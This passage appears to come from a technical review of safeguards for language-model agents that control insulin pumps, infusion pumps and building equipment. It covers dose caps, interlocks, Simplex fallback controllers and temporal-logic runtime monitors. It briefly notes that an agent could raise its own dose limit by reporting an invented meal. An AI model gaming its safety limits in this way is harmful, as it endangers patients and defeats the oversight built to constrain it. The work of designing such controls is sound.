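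The main US guidance is the FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), which is still in force but not binding. It recommends that manufacturers provide a safety assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. For example, a manufacturer might claim that the pump never exceeds the on-board limit, and the evidence would include tests in which the pump restarts between two doses.

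Several hazards in the FDA's list apply to agents. One is delivering too many boluses because the user forgets earlier ones or the pump's record of them is corrupted. Another is a user working around a limit that doesn't suit the treatment. In the guidance, the FDA also asks manufacturers to analyse how each safety mechanism could itself cause harm, using the same four kinds of fault as STPA. For instance, a lockout that blocks insulin when glucose is low can be held too long. If a faulty sensor reports 60 mg/dL all night, the patient may go without insulin until morning.

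### Approved software that already doses insulin

For years, conventional software has given insulin without a person approving each dose. The FDA regulates the pump and the software that commands it as separate devices, each with its own "special controls", which are legal requirements for that type of device.

The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers pumps that accept commands from another device. Such a pump must

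- authenticate the controller through secure pairing,
- keep operating safely if it receives data outside the specified bounds,
- maintain safe treatment if the connection fails, and
- keep a record of deliveries, commands, confirmations, faults and alarms.

The label must give the pump's smallest and largest basal rates and boluses. It must also describe how accurately the pump delivers small, medium and large boluses. These accuracy figures help a designer decide how far below a harmful dose to set the limit.

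The software belongs to a class called interoperable automated glycemic controllers, which calculate insulin doses from glucose readings and command a pump to deliver them. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data from the controller's intended users. The software may take readings only from an approved type of sensor and command only an approved type of pump, unless the FDA accepts an alternative. Manufacturers must warn against use in children unless data or other information shows it is safe for them. The label must also report how often severe hypoglycaemia, which too much insulin can cause, and diabetic ketoacidosis, which too little can cause, occurred in the clinical study.

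Neither classification sets a maximum insulin dose. The manufacturer chooses the limits and has to show that the device is safe with them.

Tandem's Control-IQ became the first controller in the class in 2019. In December 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared Insulet's Omnipod 5 algorithm, which runs on the pump. Medtronic's SmartGuard automatically adjusts the basal rate and gives correction boluses, according to a clearance summary reproduced by Innolitics. SmartGuard is for people aged seven or older with type 1 diabetes. All three are conventional control algorithms, not language models.

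An agent that calculated insulin doses and sent them to a pump would appear to fit the definition of a glycemic controller. Its developer would then need clinical data, which neither of the insulin agents described earlier has. Using an approved pump would not replace those data, because the pump's special controls help ensure that a command arrives intact and that the pump delivers it accurately, but don't show that the dose was right.

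### Five limits on insulin doses

An insulin gateway can combine five limits. Let *D* be the largest single dose, *W* the largest total within a set period, and *B* the cap on insulin on board. If the pump has already delivered *w* units in that period and *b* units are still active, the largest dose the gateway permits is

*u*max = min(*D*, *W* − *w*, *B* − *b*),

or zero if this is negative. The other two limits also set it to zero: a minimum interval since the last dose, and a lockout when glucose is low or falling quickly. The basal rate needs its own maximum, and basal insulin above the patient's normal rate should count towards the insulin on board.

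#### Four doses in an hour

Suppose a patient's glucose is 250 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. With no food and no insulin on board, the correction dose is

(250 − 110) / 40 = 3.5 units.

An agent gives 2 units, sees no effect after 20 minutes because insulin acts slowly, and asks for 2 more. It does the same at 40 and 60 minutes. Each dose is below the 3-unit single-dose cap, but the total is 8 units, which implies a fall in glucose of 320 mg/dL, more than the patient's starting level. The patient would have a medical emergency long before the insulin had finished acting.

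The table shows how many units each limit would allow on its own. The last column gives the glucose level expected once all the insulin has acted.

| Limit | 0 min | 20 min | 40 min | 60 min | Total | Implied glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units per dose | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Below zero |
| At least 30 minutes between doses | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 90 |
| 3.5 units on board, ignoring decay | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 110 |
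| 3.5 units on board, halving every 90 minutes | 2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 59 |

The minimum interval happens to work here because each dose is small. If the agent had requested 3 units each time, the same rule would have allowed 6 in total.

The on-board cap gives exactly the right total if the calculation ignores decay. But the estimate of on-board insulin falls as the insulin acts, so the cap allows more to be delivered. In the last row, the estimate stays within the cap throughout, yet the patient's glucose ends at 59 mg/dL, which is hypoglycaemia. The insulin no longer counted in the estimate had already lowered the patient's glucose, so the patient no longer needed a full 3.5 units, but the cap stayed the same.

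The remedy is to recalculate the cap from the present glucose *G*:

*u* ≤ (*G* − 110) / 40 − *b*.

Each unit of insulin that has acted lowers *G* by 40, which reduces the first term by one, and each unit that has yet to act is counted in *b*. Either way, a unit already given reduces the next dose by one unit, so the total stays at 3.5 units however fast the insulin decays. This holds only if the estimates of sensitivity and insulin on board are right and the patient doesn't eat. Sensor readings also lag behind blood glucose, so *G* may be too high while glucose is falling. The gateway should therefore also keep the fixed limits.

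A limit on the total delivered over a set period catches repeated small doses that never bring the insulin on board up to its cap. Suppose the agent gives half a unit every 30 minutes. With the same 90-minute half-life, the insulin on board levels off at about 2.4 units, below the 3.5-unit cap, although the patient receives 24 units a day. A limit of 3.5 units in any four hours would stop the eighth dose. This limit needs a reliable record of deliveries but no estimate of decay.

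#### Making room for meals

These limits are for correction doses, and meals need more insulin. If the patient needs one unit for every 10 g of carbohydrate, a 60 g meal requires 6 units. A 3.5-unit cap would leave the dose 2.5 units short and glucose about 100 mg/dL too high.

The gateway can raise the cap for a meal, but only if the patient announces it, because an agent that could report meals could raise its own limit by inventing one. The gateway should also accept each meal only once, so that a repeated message doesn't add another 6 units to the cap.

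### The override layer in LLM-T1D

Sarkar's controller, LLM-T1D, has a published design for such limits. Its safety override layer has two main rules:

- It clips any bolus that would take insulin on board above the patient's cap, as in the earlier example. It estimates insulin on board with an exponential decay.
- If glucose is falling rapidly near the hypoglycaemic range, it sets any bolus to zero. Sarkar's example thresholds are a fall of more than 2 mg/dL per minute and glucose below 100 mg/dL. The basal rate continues.

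Sarkar bases the limits on details such as the patient's total daily insulin and insulin sensitivity but gives no value for the cap.

With the example thresholds unchanged, the lockout starts late. Glucose falling at 2 mg/dL per minute drops from 100 to 70, the bottom of the usual target range, in 15 minutes. Insulin under the skin can take hours to absorb and clear, so a bolus given at 120 mg/dL during such a fall would act mostly after the patient was low. The lockout could instead block a bolus if glucose, at its present rate of change, will be below 100 in 30 minutes. At a fall of 2 mg/dL per minute, that rule would block boluses below 160.

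Glucose can also be low without falling. At a steady 75 mg/dL with no insulin on board, neither rule blocks a bolus that is under the cap. A minimum glucose level for correction boluses, such as 110 mg/dL, would block it. A complete design also has to reduce or stop the basal rate when glucose is low, as many commercial systems do.

LLM-T1D also has an anomaly detector that compares the dose with the model's explanation. If the model requests a large bolus and writes "glucose is falling rapidly", the system discards the request, switches to a preset basal rate and alerts a person. But if the model misreads a falling trend as a rising one, the dose and the explanation will be consistent, and only the numerical limits can stop the bolus.

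The reinforcement-learning controller that LLM-T1D imitates has a ceiling built into its output. It produces a number *a* between −1 and 1, which a formula converts to an insulin rate:

*I* = *I*max × e^(*η*(*a* − 1)).

The rate reaches the patient's maximum, *I*max, at *a* = 1 and is lower for every other output. The constant *η* sets how steeply the rate rises. If *η* were 4, for example, an output of 0 would give about 2% of the maximum, which leaves most of the scale for fine adjustments at low rates. The language model writes its dose as text and could write any number, so the safety layer has to limit the dose.

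### When a limit suits most patients but not this one

A limit that protects a typical adult can be useless for a child. The adult in the example needs 3.5 units to come down from 250 to 110 mg/dL. A small child whose glucose falls by 150 mg/dL per unit needs about 0.9 units for the same correction, and 3.5 units would imply a fall of 525 mg/dL. An adult with strong insulin resistance, whose glucose falls by only 10 mg/dL per unit, needs 14 units, so a 3.5-unit cap would block most of the treatment.

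Per-patient limits solve only part of this, because a patient's sensitivity to insulin changes. If exercise raises it from 40 to 60 mg/dL per unit, the usual 3.5 units would lower glucose by 210 mg/dL, from 250 to 40. Illness can have the opposite effect and make a normally generous cap too low. The gateway could apply a lower cap after exercise and let it expire after a set time. Only the patient or a clinician should be able to raise the cap during illness, because raising it by mistake could cause an overdose.

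A hard limit on a drug's infusion rate can block a dose the patient needs as well as a mistake. The Bogotá pumps had a hard limit of 0.8 µg per kilogram per minute for noradrenaline, which raises dangerously low blood pressure. Staff tried to program rates from 0.9 to 280. The highest rate was 350 times the limit and almost certainly a mistake, but a doctor may have wanted 0.9 for a patient in severe shock, and the limit blocked that too. Kuitunen and colleagues in Helsinki used only soft limits, which staff can override, because their patients occasionally need more than the usual maximum.

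An agent still needs a hard limit. The hospital can set it near the top of the usual range and let a clinician authorise more for a named patient. A second, higher limit should cap what the clinician can authorise and be low enough to stop a 350-fold error. The authorisation should expire, and the agent should be able to request it but not grant it.

Refusing a command should not stop a drug that the patient depends on. If the gateway rejects a new noradrenaline rate, the pump should continue at the old rate and alert a clinician, because blood pressure can collapse within minutes if the infusion stops. If the gateway rejects an insulin bolus, the pump should normally continue the basal rate. Pausing basal insulin is right when glucose is low, but the pause needs a time limit and an alarm, because a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis within hours without insulin.

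Drug libraries can also include lower limits, which trigger a warning when a dose is too small. The gateway should respond to these by alerting a person rather than raising the agent's dose, because the agent may have chosen a low dose for a good reason, such as falling glucose.

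## Interlocks and fallback control that do not depend on the agent

The command gateway can apply its limits only while it is running and its sensor readings are correct. If it crashes, or a faulty sensor keeps reporting the same value, something else has to protect the room or the patient. An interlock blocks or forces an action when a physical condition holds, regardless of the controller's command. A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the agent fails or the gateway rejects its commands.

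### Why protection must be separate

Emerson, which makes industrial control systems, published an example from Ed Marszal of Kenexis about a refinery heater with a single flow sensor. The controller used the sensor to regulate flow, and a safety shutdown used it to detect low flow, which could overheat the heater's tubes. In cold weather the sensor's insulation fell off, its lines froze and the reading stuck. When an operator lowered the flow setpoint, the stuck reading stayed above it, so the controller closed the valve and stopped the flow. The shutdown could not detect the loss because it relied on the same reading.

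An insulin pump could fail in the same way. In the DiabAgent episode where the glucose sensor read far too high, a low-glucose lockout that used only that sensor could have let more insulin through.

It is also dangerous for the protection to share other parts with the controller. If the protection runs on the controller's computer, one crash can stop both. If it depends on the building network, a flood of messages from a malfunctioning agent could delay the signal that closes a damper. One blown fuse can disable both if they share a power supply.

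IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants such as refineries. IEC 61511 doesn't cover offices or insulin pumps, but its reasoning carries over. IEC (2003) requires enough separation that the ordinary control system cannot compromise the protection. Sometimes the failure of a shared sensor or valve would create the very danger that the protection guards against. The plant then has to show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable. (A 2016 edition, amended in 2017, has replaced this text, as BSI's *BS EN 61511-1:2017+A1:2017* (2017) records.)

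Separation also makes maintenance easier. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) notes that plants change their control systems far more often than their safety systems. An agent's operators might change its prompt or model every few weeks. If an interlock ran in the same program, they would have to retest the interlock after each change.

IEC 61511 grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function fails fewer than 1 in 10 times it is needed, and each higher level cuts this limit tenfold, to 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. Under the 2003 text, a plant may not assume that an ordinary control system has dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), or that it reduces a risk by a factor of ten or more. A gateway on an ordinary building server belongs in this category, however good its rules are.

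### How a common cause undoes the second layer

Suppose a heating coil has two layers of protection against freezing, and each fails on 1 in 100 of the mornings when it should act. If the failures are independent, both layers fail on 1 in 10,000 of those mornings.

Now let *p* be the probability that one layer fails, and let *β* be the share of failures whose cause affects both layers. The probability that both fail is roughly

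*P* = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both layers fail | Benefit of the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 50-fold |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 9-fold |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 2-fold |

The last row could describe two layers that share a sensor, if that sensor causes half of each layer's failures. Even separate sensors can fail together if they are the same model in the same damp duct. exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems* gives the IEC 61508 ranges for *β* as 1% to 10% for field equipment and 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics. Maintenance records from six petroleum facilities yielded higher values than many data sources give, which suggests caution about the low end of these ranges.

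### Interlocks in a building

IEC 60730, a standard for automatic electrical controls, sorts control functions by how much safety depends on them. Intertek (2026), a testing company, explains the three classes:

- Nobody relies on a class A function for safety.
- A class B function prevents fire, electric shock or injury, and must tolerate a single fault.
- A class C function prevents special hazards such as explosions, and must also tolerate a second fault.

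Renesas' *IEC/UL 60730 Functional Safety* lists room thermostats as class A and the thermal cut-off in a laundry machine as class B. A designer who relies on the gateway to prevent injuries is treating it as at least class B, which requires a functional safety evaluation. It is usually easier to leave that job to dedicated devices such as these:

| Interlock | Condition | Forced action |
|---|---|---|
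| Freeze thermostat | Air at a water coil falls to about 3 °C | Stop the supply fan and close the outdoor-air damper |
| Refrigerant pressure cut-out | Pressure leaving the compressor is too high | Stop the compressor |
| Boiler limit | Water exceeds its safe temperature | Shut off the burner |
| Smoke control | The fire alarm system detects smoke | Take over the fans and dampers |

A freeze thermostat typically has a long, thin sensing tube strung across the coil. It responds to the coldest short stretch of the tube, so it can detect a cold spot that an averaging sensor would miss. Its contact is wired into the fan's control circuit, so it can stop the fan even if the building network is down. If an agent opens the outdoor-air damper fully on a freezing morning, the thermostat can still keep the coil from freezing.

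The pressure cut-out protects the refrigerant circuit when, for example, a condenser fan fails and the circuit can't release its heat. Many cut-outs need a person to reset them. The agent should have no reset command, because it could keep restarting the compressor without fixing the cause. The IEC similarly requires a protective system to hold the safe state until someone resets it, unless the safety specification says otherwise.

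A boiler limit is separate from the thermostat that normally controls the water temperature, so it still works if the thermostat sticks. The burner also has a flame detector that closes the fuel valve if the flame goes out, because unburnt gas can explode.

Smoke control can conflict with the other interlocks. It may require a fan to run at full speed to exhaust smoke when the freeze thermostat would stop the same fan. The designer has to decide beforehand which takes priority, and it is normally smoke control, because a burst coil does less harm than a stairwell full of smoke.

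### Interlocks inside a pump

Many hospital pumps detect air by sending ultrasound through the tubing. Air transmits ultrasound poorly, so a weak signal indicates a bubble, and the pump stops before the bubble reaches the patient.

An occlusion detector sounds an alarm when a blockage in the tubing raises the pressure, but it responds slowly at low infusion rates. If the line can take up an extra 0.2 mL before the alarm sounds, detection takes about 7 seconds at 100 mL per hour but 12 minutes at 1 mL per hour. That 0.2 mL can enter the patient all at once when the blockage clears. An agent that had meanwhile raised the rate because the drug seemed to have stopped working would add to the overdose.

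A watchdog timer is a separate circuit that the pump's program must reset at short intervals. If the program hangs, the timer runs out, and the circuit stops the motor and sounds an alarm. The program should reset the timer only after completing its safety checks. Otherwise, one part of the program could keep resetting it while another part is stuck.

The motor-rate check uses a second processor to count the motor's turns. If each turn delivers 0.1 units of insulin and the pump has accepted a dose of 1.5 units, the processor cuts the motor's power after 15 turns. This stops a runaway motor but not a wrong dose. If the gateway approves 15 units by mistake, the motor can make 150 turns and still pass the check.

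### The Simplex architecture

Interlocks often stop equipment that people need. The Simplex architecture keeps the equipment running by combining an untrusted controller with a simpler, trusted one. A decision module lets the untrusted controller run until the trusted one has to take over. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

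*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as a real example of fallback control. The aircraft's normal flight software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

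The decision module rejects a command only if the trusted controller might be unable to keep the system safe afterwards. It doesn't need to work out whether the command is good, so the design suits a language-model agent, whose choices nobody can verify in advance. In Sha's human parallel, a patient can press a button for more morphine after surgery, and the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

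There is little direct evidence from language models so far. *ADMITBench* (2026) separates a model that proposes industrial actions from an independent evaluator that decides whether they are admissible. But it is a benchmark and does not switch controllers in real time, so it lacks the safety guarantee of a verified Simplex system.

#### When to hand over

A state is recoverable if the trusted controller can start there and keep the system safe from then on. The decision module has to switch before the system leaves the recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to subtract a margin based on the fastest possible change and the time between checks. With the other delays included, the margin is

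*m* = *r* × (*t*detect + *t*respond),

where *r* is the fastest rate of change, *t*detect is the longest time before the module notices a problem, and *t*respond is the time the trusted controller needs to act.

Suppose the air at a heating coil can cool by up to 2 °C per minute. The module checks the temperature every minute, the sensor lags by half a minute, and the outdoor-air damper takes a minute and a half to close. The air can therefore cool by up to 2 × (1 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 6 °C before the damper closes. To keep the air above 4 °C, just warmer than the freeze thermostat's trip point, the module has to hand control to the fallback at 10 °C.

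If the module ran only when the agent did, every five minutes, the margin would be 14 °C and the fallback controller would take over at 18 °C. It would then be in control for most of the winter. The module should therefore run on its own, faster clock.

Insulin is harder, because stopping the pump doesn't remove insulin already in the body. Take the earlier patient, whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit. Ignoring food and basal insulin, glucose *G* with *b* units on board will end up near *G* − 40*b*. At 150 mg/dL with 2 units on board, the patient ends at 70, the bottom of the target range. With 3 units on board, the patient ends at 30, and no controller that can only withhold insulin could prevent it. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute and the reading is 15 minutes behind, the true level is 30 lower than it appears. The module should therefore hand over when *G* − 40*b* drops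 below 100. (Shields, covered in a later section, apply the same idea to more complicated systems.)

The trusted controller also needs protection from faults in the computer it runs on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design covers only faults in the complex controller. An operating-system crash could also stop the decision module and the trusted controller, so they should have their own hardware.

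### Choosing a safe state

Switching off an electric heater is usually safe for a few hours, although in freezing weather the pipes may burst if it stays off. Stopping a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure, such as noradrenaline) can kill the patient, so the safe fallback is usually to continue the infusion at a clinician-approved rate and sound an alarm.

The safe state also determines what should happen in a power cut. A spring can close an outdoor-air damper without electricity, but a noradrenaline pump needs a battery to keep running. For protective equipment that needs power to reach its safe state, IEC requires a backup supply and a way to detect a power loss or a broken circuit.

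Two safe states can be dangerous together, and IEC requires designers to identify such cases. For example, a freeze thermostat may stop the supply fan while the exhaust fans keep running. The exhaust fans then draw freezing air into the building through doors and cracks.

### Fallback in closed-loop medical devices

IEC 60601-1-10 is the standard for developing physiologic closed-loop controllers, which adjust a patient's treatment automatically. Its scope includes neural networks, according to Slovenia's edition (SIST, 2008), so it appears to cover an agent that doses insulin from glucose readings.

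In the standard, "fallback mode" is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation. The FDA's nonbinding *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends following the standard's fallback clause and adds practical advice. If a sensor disconnects, for example, the device can alert the user and continue treatment at a preset level. It should also show how much drug it has delivered, the recent vital signs and why it entered fallback mode.

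Falling back to a preset level avoids holding the agent's last rate, which could cause an overdose if the sensor failed just after the agent had raised it. The preset level also has to be safe for as long as a person takes to respond. If a nurse may need ten minutes to reach the bed, the level must be safe for at least ten minutes. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider reaction times and verify that users can do what the fallback mode requires of them. It also says the device should not impede a user who needs to take over.

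The FDA warns that an automatic controller may keep a vital sign steady while the patient deteriorates, so the usual alarm never sounds. If a patient is bleeding internally, for instance, the controller may hold blood pressure at its target by giving more and more noradrenaline. The device therefore needs an alarm for a rising dose as well as one for low blood pressure.

Who can stop treatment also varies. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025) describes nerve stimulators for which clinicians set the limits and fallback modes, and patients may have an emergency stop. A patient who depends on noradrenaline should not have an emergency stop for it.

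The FDA's guidance makes no specific recommendations on machine-learning design and advises manufacturers to discuss it with the agency. It therefore leaves open how a developer should test a language model's handovers.

### Google's data-centre cooling

By 2018, Google had given AI direct control of the cooling in several data centres. The system used neural networks to predict energy use and temperature, and it chose new actions every five minutes. It was not a language-model agent, but its safeguards would suit one. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, list eight:

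- monitoring for violations of the safety constraints
- automatic failover to a neutral state
- smooth transfer during failover
- two layers of checks on each action
- constant communication between the cloud and the plant
- rejection of actions in which the AI had low confidence
- conventional rules as a backup
- human override

The first layer of checks compared each action with the operators' constraints, and the plant's local control system then applied its own constraints. Only the confidence test relied on the AI's estimate of its own reliability.

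Google reported average energy savings of around 30%, up from 12% at launch, although it had deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range. It compared energy use with past performance, and Gamble and Gao do not report how often the system fell back. The savings therefore show that AI control can still be worthwhile with safeguards in place, but not how well the safeguards work.

Many newer data centres cool their computer racks with piped liquid, which can leak. NVIDIA (2026) describes software that coordinates the response to a leak. The computing side may stop workloads and isolate machines, while the building management system controls the power circuits and coolant valves. Operators configure the response in advance according to the leak's location and the number of devices affected. The order of these steps matters because closing a valve while the chips are still working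 hard could overheat them. An agent could help investigate a leak afterwards, but it doesn't need to be able to change that sequence.

### Handing over and returning control

A fallback controller can cause trouble if its first command is far from the agent's last one. Suppose the agent has left a chilled-water valve 40% open, and the fallback is a proportional-integral controller with the output

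*u* = *Ke* + *I*,

where *e* is the present error and *I* is the part built up from past errors. If *K* is 5% per degree and the air is 2 °C too warm, the first term is 10%. Setting *I* to 30% at the moment of handover makes the output 40%, so the valve doesn't jump. If the controller had been running unused in the background, *I* might have grown to 90%, and the valve would have opened fully.

Another method is to blend the two controllers' outputs and gradually shift the weight from one to the other. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes this for systems that are sensitive to sudden changes, such as pacemakers. However, blended control is difficult to certify formally, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). Smoothness also matters less in an emergency;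 a freeze thermostat, for example, should close the damper as fast as it can move.

Returning control to the agent needs a stricter condition than taking it away. If the coil's fallback took over at 10 °C and gave control back at 10.1 °C, the agent and the fallback could alternate every few minutes. The decision module could instead wait until the air had stayed above 14 °C for 15 minutes. After an interlock trip, a person should find the cause before allowing the agent to resume.

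The gateway also needs a record of what happened while the agent was not in control. The FDA recommends that a device ask the user about any treatment given in the meantime. If a nurse injects 3 units of insulin by hand and nobody records it, the gateway might calculate that no insulin is on board and permit another 3.5 units. The agent needs the same record in its prompt, or it may attribute the fall in glucose to its own last dose.

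## Monitoring sequences of commands and faulty readings

Numerical limits and interlocks mostly apply to one moment at a time. An agent can satisfy all of them and still do harm through a series of commands or by acting on a faulty reading. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a running system's sequence of events against stated rules, so it has to store some history. It can run inside the command gateway or beside it.

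| Pattern | Example | What the monitor stores |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated small doses | Half a unit of insulin every 30 minutes | The total delivered in the last four hours |
| Rapid switching | The agent alternates between two controllers every five minutes | The time since the last switch |
| Missing response | The agent lowers the supply-air setpoint and the air does not cool | The command and a deadline |
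| Stale data | A stuck sensor keeps sending the same temperature | The recent readings |

The gateway's check on the age of readings misses a stuck sensor, because each repeated value arrives with a new time stamp.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared several safeguards for robot-like agents in 1,000 simulated trials. Checks before an action worked about equally well in every method that had them. When conditions drifted during the action, continuous monitoring detected 61.3% of the violations, while the other methods detected none. The share of trials in which the agent carried on unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2%.

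### Writing rules about time

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. **G** *p* means that *p* is true at every step from now on, and **F** *p* means that *p* is true now or at some later step. A range in brackets sets a time window, so **F**[0,3] *p* means that *p* is true now or within the next three steps. The sign ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then".

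#### A rule against rapid switching

Suppose an agent chooses between two controllers every five minutes, and the engineer wants at least 15 minutes between switches. If *w* means "a switch takes place", the rule is

**G**(*w* ⇒ **G**[1,2] ¬*w*).

After any switch, the next two steps must not contain another switch. The monitor needs only a counter, which it sets to 2 after each switch and reduces by one at each step.

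| Step | Agent requests a switch | Counter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | The switch goes ahead |
| 2 | No | 2 | |
| 3 | No | 1 | |
| 4 | Yes | 0 | The switch goes ahead |
| 5 | Yes | 2 | The switch would break the rule |

A check of the single command at step 5 would find nothing wrong, since both controllers are on the permitted list.

#### A rule about a missing response

Let *p* mean "the agent lowers the supply-air setpoint by at least 1 °C" and *q* mean "the supply air is within 0.5 °C of its setpoint". The rule

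**G**(*p* ⇒ **F**[0,3] *q*)

gives the air three steps, or 15 minutes, to follow. In the traces below, the agent lowers the setpoint from 16 to 14.5 °C at step 1.

| Step | Working valve | Steps left | Stuck valve | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 °C | 3 | 16.0 °C | 3 |
| 2 | 15.3 °C | 2 | 15.9 °C | 2 |
| 3 | 14.8 °C | Rule met | 15.9 °C | 1 |
| 4 | 14.6 °C | | 16.0 °C | Rule broken |

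In the stuck-valve example, the monitor can report a fault after 15 minutes and block further reductions, because these would only leave the building with a very low setpoint once the valve came free.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a countdown of this kind for traffic rules, such as the rule that a car must move off within ten seconds of a green light. The countdown as printed reports a violation one step later than the paper's formula requires. That step is a tenth of a second for the car, but it would be an hour for an insulin agent that decided hourly.

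#### Rules about totals

Some rules constrain the total time a condition holds instead of setting a deadline. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that measures this total and applies it to automated insulin delivery. Over 24 hours, glucose must be below 70 mg/dL for less than 4% of the time, above 180 for less than 25%, and in between for at least 70%.

A sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day, and 4% of 288 is 11.5. The twelfth low reading therefore breaks the low-glucose rule, whatever the remaining readings are. The monitor can also confirm before the day ends that the rule will be met. For example, if it has counted three low readings and only eight readings remain, the total cannot reach twelve.

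### A leak that came back

Two simulated 72-hour episodes from DiabAgent show the situations such rules must cover. Claude Opus 5.5 made the decisions, normally once an hour, without being told about meals or exercise. Li and colleagues ran OpenAPS, an open-source conventional insulin controller, on the same simulated patients for comparison. They chose the episodes as illustrations, so neither shows average performance.

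Episode E04 is the case of the leaking infusion site mentioned earlier. The patient is an adolescent girl whose glucose sensor also sometimes drifts upwards. The leak began within the first half hour and cut insulin delivery to 15%. The agent found the sensor error with finger-prick checks, but it kept attributing the insulin's weak effect to food or to changes in her insulin needs. It changed the infusion set at 13 hours, and delivery returned to 100%.

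The leak came back at about 24 hours and again at about 48, and the agent did not change the set either time. At 50 hours, with the sensor at the top of its display range, the agent gave another 2.5 units. Over the three days, the pump delivered 59 of the 60 boluses the agent requested.

The girl's glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL under either controller. But the agent kept it between 72 and 144 mg/dL, the benchmark's narrow target band, only 10.65% of the time, compared with 44.56% for OpenAPS. The agent had found the right explanation once and did not test it again when the same symptoms returned.

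Giving the agent more information might have helped more than having it decide more often. In a separate leak scenario, a man's treatment scored 55 out of 100 when the agent had only device data, and 98 when it also received meal reports and free-text messages. With device data alone, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours raised the score only from 52 to 62. Each score comes from a single run.

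A leak also makes treatment risky after the repair. When only 15% of each dose reaches the patient, an agent may learn to give large doses because small ones do little. Once delivery is back to 100%, the same command delivers nearly seven times as much.

### Low glucose behind a normal reading

Episode F06 is the earlier case of a sensor that read far too high. A nine-year-old girl receives her breakfast insulin, misses the meal, and then exercises. Her glucose falls, but the sensor's readings don't show it.

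At 10 hours, the agent took a meter reading to calibrate the sensor. The meter showed 50 mg/dL, while the sensor had shown about 94. Five minutes later, the agent gave her 12 g of fast-acting carbohydrate and then checked again. At 34 hours, it recalled the earlier error and took another meter reading, which was 51 when the sensor showed about 91. It gave her 15 g, and 15 minutes later the meter showed 86. On the third morning, it cut the basal rate to 20% for two hours before the expected fall.

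With the agent, the patient's glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3.47% of the episode (about two and a half hours), compared with 11.00% (nearly eight hours) under OpenAPS. OpenAPS worked from the biased sensor readings, so some of the agent's advantage may have come from the meter rather than from better reasoning. A fixed rule requiring a meter check every morning might have achieved part of the same improvement.

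The false readings in F06 rose and fell plausibly, so a test for stale data would not have caught them. Only a separate measurement could expose the error. After two readings differ as much as 94 and 50, the gateway should refuse boluses until a new meter reading agrees with the sensor.

Real sensors also give readings that are too high or too low. In *Accuracy and Safety of the 15-Day CareSens Air Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*, laboratory readings within 15 minutes confirmed only 55.1% of the sensor's alarms for glucose below 70 mg/dL, and the sensor detected 65.7% of the true lows. *What was new at the 2023 American Diabetes Association meeting?* summarises a study of 268 hospital patients in which 17% had at least one falsely low reading.

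### A rule for the leaking site

The following rule is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on patients. A correction dose of at least 1 unit counts as "unanswered" if, two hours later, glucose is still above 180 mg/dL and has fallen by less than 10 mg/dL. After two unanswered doses in a row, the gateway blocks further boluses from the agent and alerts the patient to check the infusion site.

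Let *n* mean "two doses in a row are unanswered", *b* "the pump gives a bolus the agent requested" and *c* "someone confirms a site check". The part that halts boluses is

**G**(*n* ⇒ (¬*b* **W** *c*)),

where **W** means "until, or for ever if that never happens". In this invented trace, one unit normally lowers the patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL.

| Hour | Glucose | Agent requests | Unanswered doses | Gateway |
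|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 1 unit | 0 | Permits it |
| 1 | 246 | 1 unit | 0 | Permits it |
| 2 | 250 | 1 unit | 1 | Permits it |
| 3 | 255 | 0.5 units | 2 | Refuses it and asks for a site check |
| 4 | 258 | 1 unit | 3 | Refuses it and repeats the alarm |
| 5 | 260 | 1 unit | 0, after a new infusion set | Permits it |

All of these requests would pass the dose limits described earlier. But if half of the remaining insulin acts every 90 minutes, the first two doses should have lowered glucose by about 39 mg/dL by hour 2. In E04, a rule like this would probably have triggered a request for a check well before 13 hours, and it would have triggered another when the leak returned.

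The alarm should also prompt for a meter reading, in case the sensor is at fault. The basal rate should continue, because even 15% of it is better than none. If nobody responds within an hour, the system should call someone else, and the patient may need a pen injection. The gateway must not accept the agent's statement that the site is fine.

#### False alarms

An unreported meal also raises glucose, so it can look just like a leak. If the site is sound, the rule then withholds insulin that the patient needs.

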